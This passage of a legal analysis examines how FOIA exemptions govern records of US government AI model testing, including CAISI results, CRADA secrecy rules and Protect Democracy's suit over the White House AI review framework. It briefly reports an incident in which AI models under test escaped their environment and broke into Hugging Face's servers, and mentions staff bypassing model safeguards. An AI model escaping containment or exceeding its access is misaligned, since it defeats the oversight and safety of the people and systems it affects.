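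Calculated figures are more difficult. Suppose CAISI reports that a model solved 31 tasks, and adds that this was 62% of the number the developer had privately recorded. Readers could divide 31 by 0.62 and learn that the developer's figure was 50. CAISI would have a good argument for withholding the percentage, but not the 31. If it had combined dozens of private and public inputs into a single rating, nobody could work backward to any one of them, so it would have little reason to withhold the rating. The D.C. Circuit's execution-drug ruling suggests that CAISI would have to explain how someone could recover the secret, rather than just assert that they could.

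Test transcripts contain prompts that officials wrote and answers that the company's model generated. Croake would probably have treated the whole transcript as the government's, since the hearing aids also produced the sound that the bureau measured. A developer has a better claim over answers that repeat something the company put into the model, such as hidden instructions about how to behave.

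It also matters who ran the tests. If a developer's engineers run half of them on the company's computers and send CAISI the results, those results came from a person. A requester can't tell from the phrase "joint test" in an announcement how the two sides divided the work, and may not find out until CAISI has to justify what it withheld.

### Results that an outside evaluator keeps

CAISI could also rely on tests that someone else ran. In that case, the main obstacle for a requester is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), which concerned a long-running study of diabetes treatments. A group of private doctors and scientists ran the study with about $15 million in federal grants and found that patients taking the diabetes drug tolbutamide had a higher risk of dying from heart disease. Officials relied on the study to propose warning labels and, in part, to suspend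 another drug.

Doctors who doubted the findings asked the government for the raw data, more than 55 million records on over 1,000 patients. The funding agency had a right to inspect the data and to take permanent custody of it, but had done neither. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that this unused right did not make the data agency records. Justice Rehnquist wrote that officials' reliance on the conclusions, however heavy, did not make the data agency records either. Ordering the agency to collect the data would in effect be ordering it to create a record, which FOIA does not require.

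The agency had paid another private group to check the study. That group looked at some of the raw data but sent the agency only a report, so the public still could not obtain the data it had seen. When the Food and Drug Administration later copied a small sample of the raw data during an audit, the government made that sample available.

Justice Brennan, in dissent, would have considered how much the public needed the record to understand what the government had done, and how closely the agency was tied to the record. He would have asked who prompted, paid for and supervised the work. He thought secrecy was just as harmful when a private organization kept the records on an agency's behalf.

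Under the majority's rule, if an outside evaluator tests a model for CAISI and sends it a two-page summary, a requester can ask for the summary but probably not the test logs. CAISI could also try to withhold the summary under Exemption 4, because it obtained the summary from a person, as the exemption requires. Outsourcing a test can therefore keep the underlying data outside FOIA and make the conclusions easier to withhold.

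A requester would have a stronger case if CAISI bought the test under a contract. The Court noted that the government uses grants to support someone else's work and procurement contracts to acquire things for itself, which leaves room to argue that contract data belong to the government. Congress also opened up some data from federally funded research in 1998, but the resulting rules cover only data behind published findings that an agency used to develop an action with the force of law, so they would rarely help with a voluntary AI test.

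New testing methods could make *Forsham* more important. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for computing on data that stays with its owner. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the aim is to measure AI systems rigorously even when the model, data or benchmark must remain confidential. If the software sends CAISI only a final score, CAISI will hold little else that anyone could request.

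### How a CRADA changes the rules

The agreement with OpenMined is a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner both contribute resources, such as staff or equipment, to a specified research project. The laboratory can't give its partner money, although the partner can pay the laboratory. The secrecy rules for CRADAs are in 15 U.S.C. § 3710a(c)(7).

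One CRADA rule covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, as Exemption 4 defines them, that the laboratory gets from its partner. Exemption 4 leaves an agency free to release this information, but the CRADA rule prohibits disclosure. The agency can therefore argue that Exemption 3 also applies and that it does not have to show that release would cause harm.

Congress went further for the results of the research. The laboratory's director may protect them for up to five years, which can include exempting them from FOIA, if they would have been trade secrets or confidential commercial information had they come from the partner. In effect, the director may treat the government's own findings as if the company had supplied them, which removes the objection that decided the Exemption 4 claim in the hearing-aid case.

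The director "may" grant this protection, so a requester can ask whether the director did, and for which results. The results must also be commercial and confidential. A CAISI finding that a model could help build a weapon would raise the same dispute over the word "commercial" as the developer's own finding. To decide whether the finding is confidential, a court would have to consider how the developer would have treated it if the developer had produced it. The best evidence would be how the developer treats similar results of its own.

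The five years start when the information is developed, and many AI models leave the market sooner than that. Since 2021, agencies have been able to extend the protection to a total of 30 years if the information could reasonably need longer "to reach commercialization". Congress gave nuclear technology as an example. An agency would find it hard to show such a need for a model that went on sale a few weeks after the test.

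### What kind of agreements CAISI has

CAISI's agreements with developers appear to be memoranda of understanding, not CRADAs. NIST called the ones with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding. It called the May 2026 deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only "agreements", though less than six weeks earlier it had called the OpenMined deal a CRADA in the headline. NIST also requires organizations that join its AI consortium to sign a CRADA, according to the consortium's website.

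The statute defines a CRADA by what the two sides do, so an agreement's name doesn't settle whether it is one. A developer supplies a model, CAISI supplies testers, and they carry out research together, which fits the definition fairly well. NIST could argue that the memoranda are CRADAs in substance, or that it signs a separate CRADA for particular tests. But the statute also requires each agency to keep a record of its CRADAs, so a requester could ask NIST for that record and check whether the developer is on it.

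NIST announced the five agreements but did not publish their text, so they are worth requesting too. A developer could claim confidentiality for details such as how testers connect to its systems. It would have a weaker claim over what CAISI promised in return, since those terms describe the government's conduct. Jointly negotiated terms are hard to classify because neither side simply obtained them from the other.

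NIST has published a standard form for another AI testing program, ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Under the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, an outside party gives NIST software, access credentials and AI-generated data for research. NIST signs under its general powers over standards and AI research, and the clause listing those powers does not mention the CRADA statute. NIST evidently thinks it can test other people's AI systems without a CRADA.

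If CAISI's agreements are ordinary memoranda, a promise of secrecy in them could not bring CAISI's findings under Exemption 4, just as the VA's secrecy policy did not help the VA. To withhold the findings, CAISI would have to classify them or use another exemption, most likely Exemption 5. Croake rejected Exemption 5 for the hearing-aid records because test scores and a formula are facts, not advice. But according to FOIA Wiki's *Major Supreme Court FOIA Cases*, the Supreme Court held in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that Exemption 5 can protect commercially sensitive government-generated documents. That case concerned the Federal Reserve's instructions for its own market trading. CAISI has no comparable business to protect, so it would be defending the developer's interests.

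If the agreements are CRADAs, CAISI could keep the same findings secret for five years. A developer that belongs to the consortium and also has a memorandum with CAISI might be subject to both sets of rules. The protection for a document would then depend on which agreement the developer shared it under.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while officials carried out an executive order that the President had signed a week earlier. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office later withheld the review framework, was one of the officials who told CAISI to pause. The instruction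 came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within the government.

The executive order also required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the head of OSTP, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI had warned businesses in its reports about security flaws in Chinese models.

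CAISI did publish again within weeks, but about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On July 23, it and UK AISI released the results of their tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. On a set of 41 software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. The assessment does not name the American models behind those averages.

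A request for the separate results would be a good test of the exemption. The developers would probably object to a release, because the institutes ran the American models with some safeguards disabled. But the testers made the measurements themselves, and Exemption 4 is a poor fit for any that CAISI's staff produced. Results from the British institute would raise another question about their source.

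CAISI published selectively even before June. NIST's list of CAISI news from early June included results for only a handful of models, though CAISI had run dozens of evaluations. *Wired* reported in 2025 that NIST had also completed but not released a report on a red-teaming exercise, part of the ARIA program, in which outside researchers tried to make AI systems misbehave. Exemption 4 could cover secrets that companies supplied for the exercise, but not NIST staff's own conclusions. NIST would more likely call the report an unadopted draft and rely on Exemption 5.

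When an agency stops publishing its findings, a FOIA request may be the only way for an outsider to get them, or even to learn that a test took place. Officials can decide not to publish a report for any reason, including an instruction from the White House, but to refuse a request for it they need an exemption, which they may have to defend in court. One successful request can also help everyone else, because an agency must post a released record online once three or more people have requested it.

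However, a requester will probably get less than CAISI used to publish. Staff who write for the public leave out company secrets and classified details from the start. If they expect only other officials to read a report, they have less reason to keep that material separate, and someone will have to remove it before release.

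## On what grounds did the White House withhold its AI review framework in 2026?

On October 30, 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) refused to release any records about the White House's framework for reviewing AI models, citing four FOIA exemptions. It claimed that the records contained national security secrets (Exemption 1), information that a cybersecurity law keeps from the public (Exemption 3), confidential business information (Exemption 4) and internal advice (Exemption 5). Some of these claims are strong, but two of the three that ONCD made for the framework itself look weak. The records include no model tests, but officials could make similar claims about CAISI's test reports.

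### An order with one classified part

On June 2, 2026, the President signed Executive Order 14409, which gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and a "voluntary framework with AI developers". Under the framework, a developer would work with the government to find out whether its model was covered. If it was, the government could have up to 30 days of access before the developer gave the model to anyone else. Selected "trusted partners" would also get the model early.

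In the order, the President described the benchmarking process as classified but did not describe the framework that way. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) relies on this difference. The group told the court that it wanted the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants, and the criteria for deciding who gets access, but not the benchmarks or the thresholds for coverage.

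Some of the framework's contents leaked before the request. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) cites reporting by Axios, whose sources said the framework applies to closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, leaves out open models, and does not clearly define those standards. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that logs access, and even the company's employees would face restrictions on using it.

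Officials did share the framework with some outsiders. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that participating companies would get the details and that White House staff went over the framework with industry on August 4. On August 3, an unnamed official had told Axios that the framework was finished, and that just because things were "unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". These reports are Protect Democracy's best evidence against several of the government's claims.

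### From the lawsuit to the refusal

When Protect Democracy sued on September 1, it asked the court to order the four agencies to finish searching by September 15 and release all non-exempt records by September 30. Judges rarely grant preliminary injunctions in FOIA cases, but the group cited several granted because the records would soon have been out of date. In 2020, for example, the federal court in Washington ordered the release of records about the US census before the count ended.

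The group argued that records about the framework would also become outdated, because officials were already applying it to new models. It contrasted the government's secrecy with the response to an incident in July, when AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August 26, OpenAI and two independent research organizations had published detailed accounts. Researchers working on fixes could not tell whether the government's reviewers were testing for the same failure.

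Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organizations from across the political spectrum had written to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

OSTP, the White House science office, was the first of the four agencies to release anything. It produced 132 pages, nearly all redacted, about three weeks after Protect Democracy resent its request, which is fast for FOIA. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reported learning almost nothing except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

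On September 15 the two sides filed a joint status report, in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request. According to Bot Mutiny, it now asked for:

- the text of the framework;
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms of taking part in GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities;
- documents identifying the trusted partners;
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE.

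ONCD answered for all four agencies on October 30. It withheld 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and claimed that it could not separate out any part for release. Its Vaughn index covers three kinds of record.

| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
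| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. Agreements at this stage of a FOIA case usually set dates for processing records and leave the agency free to claim exemptions, so the refusal did not necessarily break this one. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of November 6. Normally the government would next file sworn statements defending its claims, and both sides would ask the judge to rule without a trial.

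Two details in the index are useful to the plaintiff, Protect Democracy, even without the records. The messages about trusted partners begin more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules. The index also lists nothing described as the terms for GOLD EAGLE, although the group had asked for them. The agencies may have no such record, but the group can make them explain where they looked.

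### Was the framework properly classified?

Exemption 1 lets agencies withhold information that officials have "properly classified" under an executive order to protect national defense or foreign policy. The rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. To classify information, an authorized official must find that the government owns, produced or controls it, and that it fits one of eight categories. The official must also conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to describe the damage.

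The categories are broad enough to cover much of AI policy. They include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems important to it. The level of classification depends on the expected damage from release: "confidential" for damage, "secret" for serious damage, and "top secret" for exceptionally grave damage. ONCD predicted "grave damage" in its letter, a phrase that doesn't exactly match any level. This may be loose drafting, but the government should have to tell the court which level it chose.

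It should also have to say when the framework was classified. If the official who spoke to Axios was right, the framework was unclassified on August 3, and someone classified it later, perhaps after the request arrived on August 7. Officials may classify a record after someone has requested it if they have not already released it to the public. But they have to consider each document separately, and the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official must take part or direct the work. They may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

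Courts have upheld classifications made after a request, so Protect Democracy would not win on late timing alone. Its case would be stronger if ONCD had no record of a senior official making the decision, or if ONCD had classified the document only because someone asked for it.

The government has reasonable answers to the Axios quotation. The speaker was anonymous and referred to "things", not specifically to the framework. The D.C. Circuit treats classified information as public only if the same information has been officially disclosed, and an official who calls a document unclassified has not disclosed its contents. The remark is still evidence of how the White House was treating the framework at the time, and it is consistent with the wording of the President's order.

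The meetings with companies are harder to reconcile with classification, because classified information can normally go only to people who have a security clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for their work. Some employees of AI companies have clearances, so the government might show that it gave the text only to them, or that staff described the framework without revealing the classified parts. If officials emailed the document to company lawyers without clearances, the government would struggle to convince a judge that it was a national security secret.

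The government's best argument for withholding the text itself is probably that it describes how officials protect a powerful model during the review. A foreign spy who knew where the model was and who had access to it would have a better chance of stealing it. The text might also repeat a threshold from the classified benchmarking process, and that threshold would still be classified. But the government can hardly claim that releasing the 30-day review period would cause damage, because the President published it in the order.

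The claim is stronger for the names of the trusted partners. A list of organizations with early access to a model that can find software vulnerabilities would help a foreign government choose whom to hack. Even if some partners have identified themselves, the government can argue that the complete list reveals more than their separate announcements. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation for that reason.

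Judges give substantial weight to officials' predictions about national security. If ONCD followed the right procedure, this exemption is the most likely to keep the framework secret.

A judge who has doubts can also read the records in private, which would not take long for 60 pages. In a case about interviews on the war in Afghanistan, a judge ordered the government to submit for inspection the documents it had withheld under Exemption 5, according to an opinion published by Justia. Inspection does not always help the requester. In another case, the Defense Department had partly redacted a military commander's emails about Guantánamo Bay under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, among others. The judge read a sample and found that the department had properly withheld information, according to an opinion reproduced by Cetient.

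### Does a cybersecurity law cover a policy document?

Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold information that another federal law protects. That law must leave the agency no discretion to release the information, set particular criteria for withholding it, or name the types of information to withhold. If Congress passed the law after October 2009, the law must also cite Exemption 3. A court asks whether the law qualifies and then whether it covers the record.

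ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which easily qualifies. Congress passed it so that companies could warn each other and the government about cyberattacks without fear of lawsuits or publicity. Agencies must withhold two kinds of information that outsiders share with the government under the act. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a software flaw or a way to exploit it. A "defensive measure" is an action, device, procedure or technique applied to a computer system or its data to detect, prevent or reduce a threat.

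A framework for reviewing AI models is hard to fit into either definition. Congress was protecting information that others share with the government, but officials wrote the framework. A rule that lets developers give the government access to a model for 30 days also doesn't identify a software flaw or defend a computer system.

The government's best argument is that parts of the framework may come from companies. If a developer proposed a way of isolating its model during the review and shared it under the act, that procedure could qualify as a defensive measure, and copying it into the framework should not make it public. But this would protect only the copied passage, and ONCD would still need another exemption for the rest of the seven pages.

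The act also fits the names of trusted partners poorly. Developers apparently supplied the names so that officials could approve early access, and a customer's name doesn't describe a threat. ONCD could argue that early access is defensive because partners use the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do, but the name of an organization using a defensive technique isn't a defensive technique. The act would fit GOLD EAGLE's reports of software vulnerabilities much better, but ONCD listed no GOLD EAGLE records.

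Congress's extensions of the law make its expiry date less of a problem for the claim. The act lapsed on September 30, 2025, but Congress revived it about six weeks later and then extended it through September 30, 2026. According to Protect Democracy, the Senate passed a further extension through December 11, and at the start of September the House was expected to agree. ONCD cited the act on October 30, so it evidently believed the protection still applied.

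The protection for these records should survive a lapse anyway. Congress provided that the act would continue to apply to information shared before its expiration, and the newest record in the index dates from September 17.

Protect Democracy wanted the records released before Congress voted on renewal, but Congress does not have to rely on a FOIA request. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), an agency cannot use FOIA's exemptions to withhold information from Congress.

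### Can a final text be internal advice?

Exemption 5 protects memoranda and letters within or between agencies if the government could keep them from an opponent in a lawsuit. An agency must show that the record is both internal to the government and privileged. ONCD claimed the presidential communications, deliberative process, and attorney-client privileges.

The strongest withholding claim in the index is for the draft executive order, which dates from nine days before the President signed the final version. According to the index, the draft includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law, about legal authorities. Courts routinely protect from disclosure drafts and legal advice that officials wrote before a decision.

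A requester can sometimes obtain such advice by showing that the agency later adopted it as its own position. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit let the Justice Department withhold an Office of Legal Counsel opinion written for the FBI because the FBI had not adopted its reasoning. Protect Democracy would have trouble showing that the government adopted the advice here because, according to the group's complaint, officials have never specified a statutory basis for the framework.

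Strangely, ONCD offered this draft as its only record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Either the four agencies have no separate memo explaining their authority, or their search missed one. Protect Democracy could challenge the search without showing that Exemption 5 doesn't apply.

The claim for the framework itself is much weaker. The deliberative process privilege is meant to let officials speak frankly before they settle on a policy. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the privilege does not cover rules an agency has adopted, which the public is entitled to know. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Court explained that a document is final if the agency treats it as its settled position. Here, an official said the framework was complete, and White House staff then went over it with the companies that would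 use it.

Protect Democracy asked for the completed text, and ONCD listed the July 31 document. The government could reply that this document is only a late draft, but then there should be a later final version, which ONCD would also have to find.

Sharing the text with companies would also undermine the claim that it is internal. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court held that letters from Native American tribes to the Interior Department about the division of scarce water were not internal to the government, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. AI developers also have their own interests in how officials review their models, so the government could not easily describe them as its advisers. ONCD seems to accept part of this point, because it did not claim Exemption 5 for the 28 messages officials sent to companies.

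If officials gave companies the framework itself, they probably waived the deliberative privilege for it. In a 1997 case about an investigation of a former agriculture secretary, the D.C. Circuit held that the White House loses its privileges over a document when it voluntarily gives that document to outsiders, but keeps them for related records. A spoken briefing would reveal less, so it matters whether companies received the text or only heard a description.

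ONCD's best option under Exemption 5 is the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents as well as drafts. It protects communications between the President and close advisers, and material those advisers request or receive while preparing advice for the President. The government could argue that the framework carried out a presidential order and went to senior advisers for approval.

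A 2013 case shows the limits of that argument. The Center for Effective Government, a nonprofit, had requested an unclassified presidential directive on aid to developing countries. Judge Huvelle, of the federal court in Washington, read the directive in private and ordered its release. She found that officials had distributed it well beyond the President's close advisers as a policy to follow, and she objected to governing by "secret law". If officials gave the AI framework to private companies, they distributed it even more widely in one respect. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, but Protect Democracy's argument closely follows its reasoning.

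### Are the trusted partners' names business secrets?

ONCD claimed Exemption 4 for the 28 messages, saying that the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. Exemption 4 can protect a company's customer list even in officials' messages, so ONCD has a good argument for withholding the names if the developers keep them private.

The argument covers only part of what the messages contain. Suppose a developer submitted the names of 200 customers and officials approved 40. ONCD could fairly say that it can't publish the officials' choice without revealing 40 names that came from the developer. It would have a much weaker reason to withhold the number approved, the date of the approval or any conditions that officials attached.

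Some partners might never have been on a customer list. According to Protect Democracy, the White House would not say whether any foreign government would get early access. If officials added an organization themselves, its name did not come from a developer, so ONCD would have to rely on Exemption 1 to withhold it.

Other names may already be public, because AI developers often advertise their large customers and an organization may announce that it has early access to a model. Exemption 4 would no longer protect those names, but Exemption 1 might, because a partner's announcement is not an official disclosure by the government. This helps explain why ONCD claimed more than one exemption for the same names.

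### Other secrecy laws

ONCD cited only one secrecy law, but others could cover AI records, and some fit better than the 2015 act.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 may be the most important statute. It protects information that companies submit, or that the government obtains, in connection with export licenses, reporting requirements, enforcement and other operations under the act. The protected material includes license applications, licenses and licensing decisions, so the act can cover documents that officials wrote. The Secretary of Commerce may release the information if doing so is in the national interest.

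This law could apply to the June 12 directive that led Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models, because BIS issued the directive under its export-control powers. The wording of the law favors BIS, though a requester could argue that an order restricting a product worldwide is not the sort of business information Congress meant to protect. One of the 28 messages in ONCD's index is a letter from the Commerce Department, and the government might have a better Exemption 3 claim for that letter under the export law than under the 2015 act.

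An older export law had a similar clause, and in 2003 the D.C. Circuit let the Commerce Department rely on that clause even though the law had lapsed. The court concluded that Congress had intended to keep the information confidential without interruption. That decision would help the government in a dispute over a lapse in any temporary secrecy law, including the 2015 act.

The Defense Production Act lets the President collect information from companies for national defense. Under section 705(d), officials may not disclose information collected under that section if the President considers it confidential or if the company asks for confidential treatment. The company does not have to show that the information is commercial. The President can still allow disclosure by deciding that secrecy would be contrary to the interest of national defense.

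In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Section 705(d) of the act does not protect the assessments that developers now give CAISI voluntarily, because officials did not collect them under that section. If a future president made reporting mandatory under the act again, developers would get stronger protection for their test results.

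The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information about the security of systems such as power grids and banks from disclosure, if a company voluntarily gives it to the Department of Homeland Security and asks for protection. A developer's report that its model can attack power stations might qualify. But the law would not protect the same report if the developer sent it only to CAISI. If Commerce obtained a copy independently, a requester could ask for that one.

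Records held by the National Security Agency (NSA) would be especially hard to get. Under a 1959 law, the NSA does not have to disclose its functions or any information about its activities, and courts have applied the law to unclassified information. The NSA now has a leading role in measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, so a requester might be able to obtain records of a cyber test that CAISI ran alone, but not of a nearly identical one that the NSA ran.

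Congress could also write a new secrecy rule for AI. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If a law like this required confidential reports to an agency, Congress could exempt them from FOIA, but the text would have to cite Exemption 3, not just promise that officials will keep the reports confidential.

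### Dangerous information that is not classified

Even with all these laws, some information that could help people do serious harm may not be exempt. CAISI's staff might, for example, find a simple way to get past a public model's safeguards and write down the exact steps. If nobody has classified the report, Exemption 1 does not apply. Exemption 4 fits poorly because the findings are the government's own, and a final report of test results is hard to describe as deliberation. Without a CRADA or another secrecy law, CAISI might have no exemption that clearly covers the steps.

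Before 2011, an agency could probably have withheld them under Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules and practices. The D.C. Circuit had extended it to other internal records whose disclosure could help someone break the law. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a resident of Washington State asked for maps showing how far the damage from an explosion at a nearby naval base might reach. The Navy withheld the maps under Exemption 2 because an attacker could use them.

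The Supreme Court ruled against the Navy, eight to one. Justice Kagan wrote that "personnel" refers to matters such as hiring, pay and working conditions, which have nothing to do with explosives. She acknowledged that the government had good reasons to keep some information secret, but told it to use other exemptions, classify the information or ask Congress for help. Justice Breyer dissented and would have kept the broader reading because courts and agencies had relied on it for 30 years.

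Another exemption, 7(F), protects law enforcement records if their release could endanger someone's life or physical safety. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit let an agency that manages dams on the Mexican border use it to withhold maps of the areas that would flood if a dam failed. The court accepted that preventing an attack was a law enforcement purpose. CAISI could cite that case to withhold instructions that would help someone make a weapon, and the danger to life would be easy to explain.

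CAISI would find it harder to show that it compiled its report for law enforcement, because it works with companies on voluntary terms and does not police anyone. It would have a better claim if it had written the report to help the FBI or Homeland Security prevent a particular kind of attack. For an ordinary test report, CAISI would be safer asking an official to classify the dangerous passages before releasing the rest.

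## What must be released even when an exemption applies?

Since 2016, agencies have been allowed to withhold exempt information only if they foresee harm from releasing it or another law forbids disclosure. They must still release whatever they can separate from the protected parts. For a typical AI assessment, these duties should lead to a redacted document rather than a blanket refusal.

### The foreseeable-harm rule

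Congress added the foreseeable harm rule in the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, for requests made after June 30 of that year. According to the text in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, an agency may withhold information "only if" it "reasonably foresees" that release would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if the law prohibits release.

The wording comes from a 2009 memo by Attorney General Eric Holder, who said the Justice Department would defend refusals only on those two grounds. Putting it in a statute let requesters enforce it in court and meant a later administration could not drop it on its own. Congress thought agencies were withholding harmless material just because they could, especially under Exemption 5. A House committee wanted agencies to identify the harm and link it to specific information. A Senate committee added that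 fear of embarrassment was not enough to justify withholding.

In 2021 the D.C. Circuit applied the rule strictly in a case the Reporters Committee brought against the FBI. It held that an agency claiming the deliberative process privilege must explain concretely how disclosure "would", not "could", impair its deliberations. Agencies may group similar records together, but trial judges have required an explanation for each group. A Tennessee judge said the government did not need a "detailed forecast of every possible harm" (quoted in Blutstein, 2024, *Court opinion issued Oct. 21, 2024*).

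An agency that fails to show harm doesn't necessarily have to release the records. In a case brought by the group Freedom Watch, which LAW.co reproduces, the government offered no evidence of harm. The judge refused to rule for the government on the exemptions but let it try again with more evidence. A requester who wins this argument may therefore get only another round of written statements.

Congress expressly left Exemption 3, which covers disclosures that other laws forbid, out of the rule that agencies must show harm. This matters a great deal for AI records because an agency may rely on the CRADA statute or the Export Control Reform Act to withhold them. In April 2026 a judge in Washington upheld BIS's use of the export act to withhold proposals for restricting exports to foreign companies. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), the judge also said that agencies don't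 have to separate out and release the harmless parts of records they properly withhold under Exemption 3.

### What counts as harm to a developer

After *Argus Leader*, judges disagreed about what the rule requires under Exemption 4. In 2019 a federal judge in northern California held that the exemption protects confidentiality itself. On that view an agency always satisfies the rule, because releasing confidential information always makes it less confidential. Another decision from the same court that year required a separate showing of harm. A judge in Washington also required one, asking for "genuine harm" to the submitter's economic or business interests that would discourage others from sharing similar information. That phrase came from Justice Breyer's separate opinion in *Argus Leader*, so the judge was using the 2016 law to apply a test that the Supreme Court had declined to read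 into Exemption 4.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, was the first appeals court to take a side, in *Seife v. FDA* (2022). Charles Seife, a science writer, wanted records about Exondys 51, a drug for a fatal muscle disease. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had unanimously recommended against approving it, but a senior official overruled them. The FDA released about 45,000 pages but redacted parts of the manufacturer's reports on its clinical studies.

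The FDA and the manufacturer, Sarepta, argued that *Argus Leader* had made confidentiality the protected interest. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had interpreted only one word in that case, which concerned a request made before the 2016 law took effect. They reasoned that the law's harm requirement would add nothing if loss of secrecy counted as harm. They held that the agency must foresee harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests, though it doesn't have to quantify that harm.

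Seife still lost. A Sarepta executive explained how competitors could use the reports to design their own studies and predict the company's next moves. Seife's own expert, a former FDA official, conceded that the study results had a "small incremental value to competitors". The judges considered that enough, since anything that helped competitors would hurt Sarepta. They also found no exception in FOIA for information that would serve public health.

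The latest appellate ruling found on the issue is the Sixth Circuit's *Energy and Policy Institute v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026), decided on May 8. A watchdog group had asked the authority, a government-owned power company, for an insurance policy and for records about two industry groups run by a law firm. The judges began by quoting a passage from *Argus Leader* about assuring companies of privacy so that they will cooperate with the government. They then looked for commercial harm in each kind of record, although the passage might suggest that a broken promise is harm enough.

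They found it in the firm's legal advice and client lists, but not in emails about scheduling meetings or naming one of the groups. The authority had not explained how releasing those emails would hurt the firm, so it could not withhold their substance under Exemption 4. So far, neither appeals court has accepted loss of secrecy as enough by itself.

The D.C. Circuit appears not to have settled the question, but trial judges in Washington have generally required harm to the submitter's business. In March 2026 one of them ruled on the *Washington Post*'s request for crash data about cars with driver-assistance systems. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the government could withhold Tesla's software versions and crash narratives because releasing them would help competitors. Although the industry is highly competitive,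 the judge was not convinced that Tesla would be harmed by releasing data on its "operational design domain", meaning the conditions in which its system is supposed to work.

Releasing an old assessment may still cause harm. The Sixth Circuit let the authority withhold terms of an expired insurance policy because the insurer's judgments about risk could still help a potential competitor. *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (LAW.co, 2026) concerns Tyson Foods' methods for producing and labeling "climate-friendly" beef. Tyson had sold the brand only briefly and had since agreed to limits on its climate claims, but the judge upheld the withholding after the government argued that Tyson could use the work for another product. An AI developer could similarly argue that an assessment of a retired model reveals methods it still uses.

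The law is less clear when the only harm is that customers would leave after learning that a model is dangerous. The D.C. Circuit's execution-drug ruling prevents an agency from using that consequence to prove that information is commercial. But if the information is commercial for another reason, lost sales are a financial harm. A requester would argue that Congress did not want agencies to protect anyone from embarrassment. The Second Circuit's wording favors the developer, because the judges required commercial or financial harm without limiting it to harm from competitors.

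### Releasing the parts that are not exempt

FOIA requires the agency to release "any reasonably segregable portion" of a record after deleting what is exempt, a duty lawyers call segregability. Since 2016, agencies have also had to consider partial disclosure whenever they can't release a whole record.

The two duties work together, so an agency must apply the harm test to the parts of a record as well as to the whole. In *David Rudometkin v. United States* (2025), the D.C. Circuit agreed that releasing officials' discussions about choosing a chief judge for military commissions would cause harm. It still sent the case back because the government had not shown that it had released everything it could separate out without causing that harm.

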